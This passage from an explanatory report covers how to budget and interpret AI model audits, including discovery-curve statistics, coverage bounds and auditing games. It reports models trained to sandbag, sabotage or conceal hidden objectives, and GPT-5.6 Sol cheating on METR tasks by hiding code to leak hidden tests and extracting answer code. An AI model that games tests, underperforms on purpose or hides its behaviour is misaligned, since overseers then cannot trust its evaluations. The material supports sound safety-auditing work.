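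The schedule is a tighter limit than the reserve. If one person rebuilds the tools in the average time of 10 days, they will be ready at the end of the second week. The draft report goes to the developer on the following Wednesday, so the team would have only two full working days to use them. If the rebuild took 25 days, the team's access would end before the tools were ready.

A short pilot can show which case the team is in. One auditor could spend two days adapting a single probe, instruct the model to answer some easy questions wrongly, and see whether the probe can still pick out the right answers. The team would then make a new estimate:

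| After a two-day pilot (illustration) | Best, likely and worst days remaining | Average remaining | Total with pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works | 1, 3, 6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| The probe fails | 8, 14, 23 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

The team can finish the tools within its reserve if the probe works, and stop after two days if it fails. With a 60% chance of success, this plan takes an average of 2 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 3.9 person-days, compared with about 10 for a team that commits to finishing whatever happens. However, it leaves the team without white-box tools 40% of the time.

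The team could also find the ten person-days for the full rebuild by dropping the repeat biology tests, which frees five, and taking the other five from the reserve. Under the earlier scoring rule, the sandbagging module was worth 0.41, including what it added to the other two. If half of that comes from white-box evidence, the rebuild adds 0.205, or about 0.021 per day, compared with 0.020 for the biology tests. The exchange therefore gains almost nothing, and it leaves only two days in reserve for a new checkpoint or a bug. After a successful pilot, getting the same evidence takes only 3.2 more days and is clearly worthwhile.

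If the pilot fails, the team can run the sandbagging checks with prompts and transcripts alone and narrow its claim accordingly. It can also ask for more time, or ask the developer's staff, who know the network, to run the probes, though it would then have to trust their results.

Auditors can run the pilot before they get access. Paulo and colleagues chose Mamba and RWKV partly because anyone can download strong trained versions of them. If the developer names the network type when it signs the contract, the auditors can try their probes on an open model of the same type without using any of the 75 days.

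## How findings accumulate as an audit goes on

The hypothetical team starts recording failures when the first runs finish. Auditors usually find many new problems in the early days of an audit and more and more repeats later. A discovery curve shows this by plotting the number of distinct failure types found against the effort spent. A failure type is one kind of problem, such as falsifying test results, and it counts once however many times the auditors see it.

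The simplest curve shows the chance of finding a single problem. If every hour of testing has the same chance *p* of exposing it, whatever happened in the other hours, the auditors find it within *n* hours with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.05, 70 hours (just under nine person-days) give a 97% chance of finding the problem. With *p* = 0.005, they give only 30%. To reach 97% on the harder problem, the team would need about 700 hours, which is more than the 600 in the whole audit.

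### Easy problems first

A model has many problems, and some are much easier to find than others. The table shows the average result with 20 easy problems (*p* = 0.05) and 20 hard ones (*p* = 0.005).

| Hours of testing (illustration) | Easy problems found | Hard problems found | Total | New problems expected in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 35 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 |
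| 70 | 19 | 6 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 140 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.05 |

The auditors find 20 problems in the first 35 hours and only 5 in the next 35. After 70 hours, almost 15 of the 40 problems remain, and nearly all of those are hard. The auditors might still think they have nearly finished, because new problems now come about ten hours apart.

A curve can also flatten because the method has found everything it can. For a problem that the method can't reach, *p* is zero, and extra hours won't find it. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues make this point in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) about fuzzers, which are programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach. Similarly, auditors who test only in English will see their curve flatten without finding any failures that occur only in Swahili.

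In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and sent an AI agent to look for them. One model was biased against AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 when it also had a tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts. If the 1-in-16 rate is accurate, an auditor would need about 43 ordinary runs to have the same chance of finding the bias as in one run with the tool. An auditor who stopped after ten ordinary runs would quite likely have seen a flat curve at zero.

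### Two estimates of what is left

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count insect species in a rainforest, because they soon see the common species but never sample many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistical methods to software testing, treating each test input as an individual and each distinct program behaviour as a species. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the available information about the species not yet found.

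In the hypothetical audit, the team has recorded 60 failures and sorted them into 24 types. It has seen 12 types once and 6 types twice. The other 6 types account for the remaining 36 failures.

The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next recorded failure will be a new type. It divides the number of types seen once by the number of failures, which here gives 12 ÷ 60 = 20%. This works because if one of the 60 failures, chosen at random, had been found last, it would have been new only if its type was one of the 12 seen once. The team can therefore expect about one new type in its next five failures. If the 60 failures took 70 hours to find, that is roughly one new type every six hours.

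Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many types are still unseen. It squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice:

- unseen types = 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12
- total types = 24 + 12 = 36
- share found = 24 ÷ 36 = 67%

Böhme's version also multiplies the unseen number by (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size. That lowers it to 11.8 here, which makes no practical difference.

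Chao1 estimates a minimum, so the team should read the result as at least 12 unseen types and at most about two thirds found. If every type turns up *m* times on average in an audit of this size, the auditors will by chance miss a share e^(−*m*) of the types, see a share *m* × e^(−*m*) once and see a share (*m*² ÷ 2) × e^(−*m*) twice. Putting these shares into the formula gives exactly the number missed. But when some types are much rarer than others, the formula underestimates the number missed, because the rarest types add a lot to that number and very little to the number seen twice.

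Chao's formula can greatly underestimate the number of unseen problems. In the invented mix of 40 problems, the auditors could count how many of the 70 hours each problem turned up in and apply the same formulas to those counts. On average, about 7.0 problems would turn up in exactly one hour and 4.5 in exactly two. Chao's formula would then estimate that about 5 problems were unseen, when nearly 15 remain. The Good-Turing estimate would be 7.0 ÷ 70 = 0.10 new problems in the next hour, which is almost exactly right. Auditors can therefore predict how many new problems they will find in the next few hours much better than they can estimate how many they have missed in total.

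### How the estimates go wrong

Both estimators assume that auditors draw failures independently from the same pool, use the same method throughout, and can group the failures correctly. Audits often violate all of these assumptions.

Communication between auditors can distort both estimates. Suppose that each time an auditor finds a one-off failure, a colleague reproduces it and records it again. The team now has 72 recorded failures, with no types seen once and 18 seen twice. Both estimates fall to zero, although the team has found nothing new. If auditors instead skip failures that a colleague has already reported, they record fewer repeats and the estimated number of unseen types is too high. A team using these formulas should record independent finds and deliberate reproductions separately.

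The 20% chance applies only to the next failure found by the same method as the first 60, because a different method samples a different pool of failures. If the team switches from reading transcripts to fine-tuning the model, the old counts don't predict what it will find, so it should start a new curve.

Grouping is probably the weakest point, because it depends on judgement. One auditor might treat "invents a test result" and "invents a citation" as two types, while another might call both fabrication. The table shows what happens if the team changes its mind about just four types.

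| Grouping of the same 60 failures (illustration) | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Unseen types, at least | Share found, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 24 | 12 | 6 | 20% | 12 | 67% |
| Four types seen once merged into two pairs | 22 | 8 | 8 | 13% | 4 | 85% |
| Two types seen twice split into four | 26 | 16 | 4 | 27% | 32 | 45% |

The estimate of unseen types changes by a factor of eight, and the Good-Turing estimate by a factor of two. False alarms have a similar effect to splitting, since they often turn up only once. The team should write its grouping rules before it looks at the counts, and report the result under both a stricter and a looser grouping.

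A related method, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, is to take two samples and count how many fish appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the two samples aren't independent. The objection is at least as strong for language models, whose failures are harder to tell apart than crashes.

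*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes a check that requires no extra testing, which is to recalculate an estimate with a different sampling unit, such as 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones. The result should stay about the same, because the block size is arbitrary. Auditors could use transcripts as the unit and then working days. If the two estimates differ widely, auditors shouldn't rely on either, though agreement wouldn't prove that both are right.

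Even a sound estimate describes only what the auditors would find. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that the formula's meaning depends on who does the sampling. Applied to a fuzzer's inputs, it estimates the risk that the fuzzer has missed something, but estimating the risk to users requires a sample of users. The 20% in the example is therefore not the chance that a customer's next bad experience will be of an unknown kind.

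### Evidence from software, usability tests and bug bounties

Böhme tested the ecological methods on six programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The worked example in *STADS* is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads images. AFL counts paths, which are distinct routes through the program's code.

| Time | Inputs generated | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|
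| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 98% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 99.7% |

The last six days added about two percentage points, so a researcher with these estimates could have stopped after the first day and lost little. But the early estimate was less reliable than it looks. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, or 77.6% of an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, which would put the share found at 12 hours at 91%. Chao1 should give a minimum, but its 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than the one after a week, possibly because AFL chooses new inputs partly on the basis of earlier results and so doesn't sample at random.

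Böhme also forecast how much of the code AFL would cover later in the run. Eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. The largest miss was a forecast made ten minutes into the run, which put coverage at 71.7% by the 15-minute mark, when AFL reached 83.3%. AFL's adaptive search had made a sudden jump, much as an auditor might after thinking of a new kind of prompt. All of these figures concern only what AFL can reach.

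Usability researchers count testers instead of inputs. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used 11 studies in which users or specialists looked for flaws in an interface. In their model, if the interface has *N* problems and an average tester has a chance λ of finding an average problem, *i* testers together find *N* × (1 − (1 − λ)^*i*). The model fitted the data closely, but λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with an average of 0.31. Five testers would find 84% of the problems at the average rate and only 47% at the lowest. Auditors therefore can't rely on a detection rate measured in another project.

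A model can fit the data closely and still give a poor estimate of how many problems remain. In the largest data set, 15 users of an office software package ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. Nielsen and Landauer's model put the total at 166, leaving 21 unfound. Chao's formula gives at least 39 unfound, even if exactly two users ran into each of the other 69 problems, which is the assumption that produces the lowest estimate. Nielsen and Landauer's model treats all problems as equally easy to find, and they acknowledge that it tends to underestimate the total.

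Small teams also get unstable estimates of the total. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 21% with four testers, 9% with six and 5% with ten. The hypothetical team has five auditors, so its estimate would be fairly unstable even if they worked independently.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, provide evidence over longer periods. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The rate of discovery fell roughly as 1 ÷ *t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. A programme following this trend would receive about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. Late discoveries are therefore much more common than they would be if every flaw had the same fixed chance of being found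 each hour.

Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher contributes a limited number of bugs to a programme, while new researchers keep adding more. The number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.1. Taken at face value, that exponent means doubling the researchers multiplies the bugs by 2.14, whereas doubling the time multiplies them by about 1.5. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and mindset, since a person who has used up their own ideas has a much harder time finding more bugs.

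This supports spreading 75 person-days over more people, or at least bringing in someone new partway through. But the comparison is between programmes, and those with more bugs or better rewards may attract more researchers. Findings also decline over time because researchers leave for newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs are still available. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't tell how much of the decline came from fewer remaining bugs and how much from researchers spending less time looking.

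### Looking for problems planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many problems a real frontier model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit found. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of four human teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

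Anthropic built AI agents that can play the same auditing game many times from the same starting point. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

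Repeated runs raise the success rate a lot, but by less than the formula for independent runs predicts. With a 13% chance per run, four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling "many" agents achieved only 42%. The agents may share blind spots and so repeat the same mistakes. The pooling step also has to recognise the right answer among many wrong ones, which the formula doesn't account for. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so even the 42% may overstate the agent's ability.

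AuditBench covers a wider range of problems. Its 56 models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. The investigating agent could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each setup had 16 runs per model.

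The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target model to continue. The training method for the hidden behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

An average success rate is a poor guide to the value of more runs because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. The default agent identified one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, so a second run would add almost nothing. It identified the bias against regulation in 1 in 16 runs, so five runs would find it only 28% of the time. If every behaviour had the average 35.5% chance of discovery per run, five runs would find 89% of them. The same mixture of easy and hard problems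 that flattens a human team's discovery curve also limits what repeated automated runs can do.

### What the hours bought

Only a few papers on auditing games report how long the human auditors worked. One of them, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Three or four auditors received five models and had to decide which ones were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

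| Stage | Person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice game with simple models | 40 | one sandbagging model missed |
| Main game, first phase | 160 | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Main game, second phase, with a new method | 80 | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

After 160 hours, the auditors had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They identified the missed model only in the second phase, when the rules let them train the models. Over both phases, they identified two sandbagging models in 240 hours, or one per 120 hours. The hypothetical audit has 80 hours for sandbagging checks. Its auditors have only one model to examine, but unlike the game's auditors, they can't compare harmless and sandbagging models.

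*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster result. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and gave them to an auditor along with two harmless models. The auditor classified all five correctly within the two hours allowed, an average of at most 40 minutes per saboteur.

Concealment probably explains much of the difference. In the UK game, the opposing team designed its models to fool the auditors, while Anthropic's saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. The two hours also exclude the work of an automated agent, which had already produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Neither game involved getting past a model's safeguards, so the hours can't be used to budget for that work.

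### Whether automation reaches the hard problems

Much of this automated work uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Its agents simulate a setting, hold long conversations with the target model and do a first analysis of the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and combined Petri with Bloom, a tool that tests chosen behaviours in more depth.

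Automation can make a search faster or more inventive. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the difference for software flaws. The discovery rate for simple fuzzers drops to zero after a few months. One imagined AI system works ten times as fast as human testers, but its discovery rate falls off as theirs does. More creative systems keep finding flaws after the easy ones are gone, and in the model they eventually find more, even if they work more slowly.

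Speed alone can still help auditors find rare problems. In the invented mix of 40 problems, auditors working ten times as fast would do 700 hours' worth of work in 70 hours, and would find nearly all of the hard problems as well as the easy ones. Speed would not help them find a problem that is out of reach (*p* = 0). Whether automation raises the whole curve therefore depends on whether the remaining problems are rare or out of reach, and the curve doesn't show which.

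Results from fuzzing suggest that finding rare problems this way takes a lot of computing power. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a rule, proposed that year by Böhme and colleagues, that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines adds five bugs, adding ten takes four times the original number of machines, and adding fifteen takes eight times. *UltraFuzz* disputes the rule because its machines shared the work and sped up by more than their number would suggest.

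Coordination may also help AI agents. PentesterLab (2026) summarises an experiment in which a coordinated group of agents kept finding software vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so returns had not yet begun to diminish. The group found many vulnerabilities that independently assigned agents had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. This experiment is the best sign so far that automation can reach beyond the easy problems, at least in software, where an agent can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it.

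The evidence from model audits is less encouraging. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse. The large gains came on models that were easier to audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Much stronger models are now available, so current agents would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help using their tools. But the hidden behaviours were fairly simple, and a stronger target model might hide its behaviour better.

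Giving an agent more material can distract it. When the investigator could read summaries of Petri's conversations, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model only about a third as often as those that didn't. Petri's standard scenarios at the time focused on high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. An auditor might do better to run Petri and the investigator separately and combine the results afterwards.

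In Anthropic's sabotage game, the automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs when it worked alone. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, and it had usually flagged those examples individually, but they were lost in the summary of thousands of conversations. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, also left a human to review many suspicious transcripts.

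The hypothetical team can read only 312 of its 2,700 transcripts, so it should probably follow that auditor and read mostly the high-scoring ones. This finds problems faster, but the recorded failures are not a random sample, so any estimate from them describes what the scanner flags. The team could choose 100 of the 312 at random from all 2,700. By the formula for a single problem, those 100 would give it a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts, even if the scanner always missed it.

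## How much of a system an audit can cover

An auditor who claims to have covered 80% of a system has to say what the total is. It could be the risks in the scope, the configurations the developer will ship, the languages customers write in, the lengths of task they set, or the conversations they actually have. It can't be every possible input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that software testers typically aim for even coverage of a program's inputs and outputs, while testers of AI systems want to cover the ways people will use the system after release.

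An audit's coverage can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured against possible combinations or real use. The hypothetical audit has three modules and three configurations. Suppose customers can also write in four languages and choose among three reasoning settings, which control how long the model thinks before it answers. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations. If the team tests only in English and at one reasoning setting, it covers 9 of the 108, or about 8%. But if 80% of real use is in English, and 70% of that is at the tested setting, the audit matches the language and setting of 56% of real use. The team should report both figures, since both are correct.

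### Building a coverage table

Each combination is a cell in a coverage table. For each cell, the auditors enter the number of runs, the number of different tasks those runs used and the number of failures. A failure is a run in which the model does what the auditors are looking for, such as helping with an attack it should refuse. If the auditors spread their 2,700 runs evenly over the 108 cells, each cell gets 25.

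A clean cell puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)
- for 25 runs, 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 25) = 11.3%

A model that fails one time in nine could therefore still produce a cell with no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if the model never fails, 77 if it fails once and 105 if it fails twice.

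| Cell (illustration) | Runs | Different tasks | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, release version, English, high reasoning | 25 | 25 | 0 | 11% |
| Cyber, release version, English, low reasoning | 25 | 25 | 1 | 18% |
| Cyber, release version, Swahili, high reasoning | 25 | 5 | 0 | 11% to 45% |
| Biology, release version, Swahili, low reasoning | 0 | 0 | none seen | 100% |

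The Swahili cyber cell has a range because the team ran five tasks five times each. If the model always does the same thing on a given task, the repeats add no information and the cell contains only five independent results. The last row shows why the table has to include the number of runs. Without it, an untested cell looks the same as one tested with no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly notes that a developer's reported 0%, with no denominator or rounding rule, doesn't establish that nobody saw a failure.

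A filled cell supports a claim about tasks like the ones in it, under those settings, but not about the cell next to it or a harder task in the same cell. The 95% confidence also applies to each of the 108 bounds separately, not to all of them at once. If every cell had a true failure rate of 11.3%, about five of the 108 would still show no failures by chance. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, the team would have to raise each one to about 26%.

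The team could test fewer cells more thoroughly:

| Plan for 2,700 runs (illustration) | Cells tested | Runs per cell | Bound for a clean cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 108 | 25 | 11.3% |
| Every pair of settings | 12 | 225 | 1.3% |
| English and one reasoning setting only | 9 | 300 | 1.0% |

For the middle plan, the team picks 12 cells so that any two settings, such as Swahili and low reasoning, occur together in at least one of them. Software testers call this pairwise testing. It can miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once, but it finds many of the interactions that the English-only plan can't, and the bound for each cell is nearly as tight. The main burden is the person-days needed to translate the tasks and check the translations. The hypothetical team left out its multilingual module because it didn't have enough person-days for this work.

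### What 2,700 clean runs allow

For large samples, the formula simplifies to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work published in 1934 and 1983. If all 2,700 runs are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,700, or about 0.11%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 10 million uses a day, a rate of 0.11% means about 11,000 failures. The true number could be far lower or even zero, but the audit can't rule out 11,000.

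To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. At the earlier estimate of $20 a run and 50 runs at a time, these runs would cost $6 million and take 500 days.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how often a model with a known failure rate would pass. The table gives Kaur's figures for benchmarks of 520 and 100,000 prompts, with the hypothetical audit between them.

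| True failure rate | Chance that 520 are clean | Chance that 2,700 are clean (illustration) | Chance that 100,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 6.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 76.3% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.3% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these numbers partly to defend benchmarks. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is strong evidence against a harm that would occur in 1% of tests, stronger than many critics of benchmarks acknowledge. But it is almost no evidence against a catastrophic harm that would occur once in 100,000 uses.

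All of these calculations assume independent runs, but the hypothetical audit runs each of its 150 tasks 18 times. Kaur suggests a standard correction, which divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 18 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 2,700 runs count as about 1,000 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.3%. With *ρ* = 1, they count as 150, and the bound is 2%, or 200,000 failures a day. Kaur calls this correction a rough heuristic and recommends modeling the correlation directly, but it is enough to show that the bound of 11,000 failures a day is optimistic.

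### Whether the tests resemble real use

The bound on daily failures also assumes that customers' requests are like the test tasks. If they aren't, a clean audit puts no limit on failures in use, since the requests that cause trouble could be almost absent from the tests but common among customers. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the test prompts were designed to resemble attacks, but it means that multiplying a failure rate from such a set by the number of daily users doesn't give a reliable estimate of daily failures.

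Developers can test a model in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the bad replies. Among types of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, its predictions for only 11 of 20 categories were better than assuming no change. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

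Outside auditors don't have those conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies, or 300 times a day at 10 million daily uses. Each test is a single reply, so the whole sample probably takes less work to test than 2,700 agent runs. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is least useful for the long tasks that auditors of dangerous capabilities care most about.

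Replay also misses the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. A prompt the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that both produced a refusal can have very different elicitation probabilities, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't record the difference.

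The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word.
2. Convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
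4. Extend the line to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century. Suppose auditors test 1,000 prompts and find the first two values below:

| Riskiest prompt in (illustration) | Elicitation probability | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | measured |
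| 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 with each tenfold increase. If this pattern holds, auditors who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would have about a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while 100,000 users with similar prompts would see about five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and forecasting too high is the safer error. A factor of ten is still a wide margin when a decision depends on whether a failure will happen twice a year or twice a month.

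The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so going from a few thousand prompts to billions of uses is untested. The method can also require a lot of computation. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model but requires grey-box access. When they sampled whole answers instead, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, which is feasible for short answers but not for two-hour agent runs.

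Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a case where the method underestimates risk. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they applied it to real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60. They show that this happens when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, or when the highest scores curve upwards away from the line. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts with a language model, one substance at a time, which may have made them unusually uniform and easy to extrapolate from. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its worst failures become predictable, which a developer can do but an outside auditor can't. They tested this training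 only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

In the hypothetical audit, a forecast like this could supplement the rule of three for cells with short answers. The team would need to include as many kinds of prompt as it can think of, because the forecast doesn't account for kinds the team leaves out.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of a pass

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if auditors can't agree on what counts as a success, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

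To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs it on tasks of many lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

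GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

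| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success is too generous because stealing an answer may be much easier than doing days of work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Repeating the suite ten times would narrow the intervals without settling which row to believe. Removing the loopholes would help more, and rewording the instructions might too, since METR thinks the wording affects how often a model cheats.

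### Test suites that are too easy

Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. If it passes nearly everything, the curve never falls to 50% within the suite, and the upper end of the estimate is a guess. In early 2026, METR said that relatively few of the 228 tasks in its suite were still beyond the latest models, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

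The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if these times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people, it would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

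Other suites have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra came close to the ceiling of one that measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. METR responded in November with an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like that can measure much stronger models, but people have to score them, and a three-week audit may not have time for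 that.

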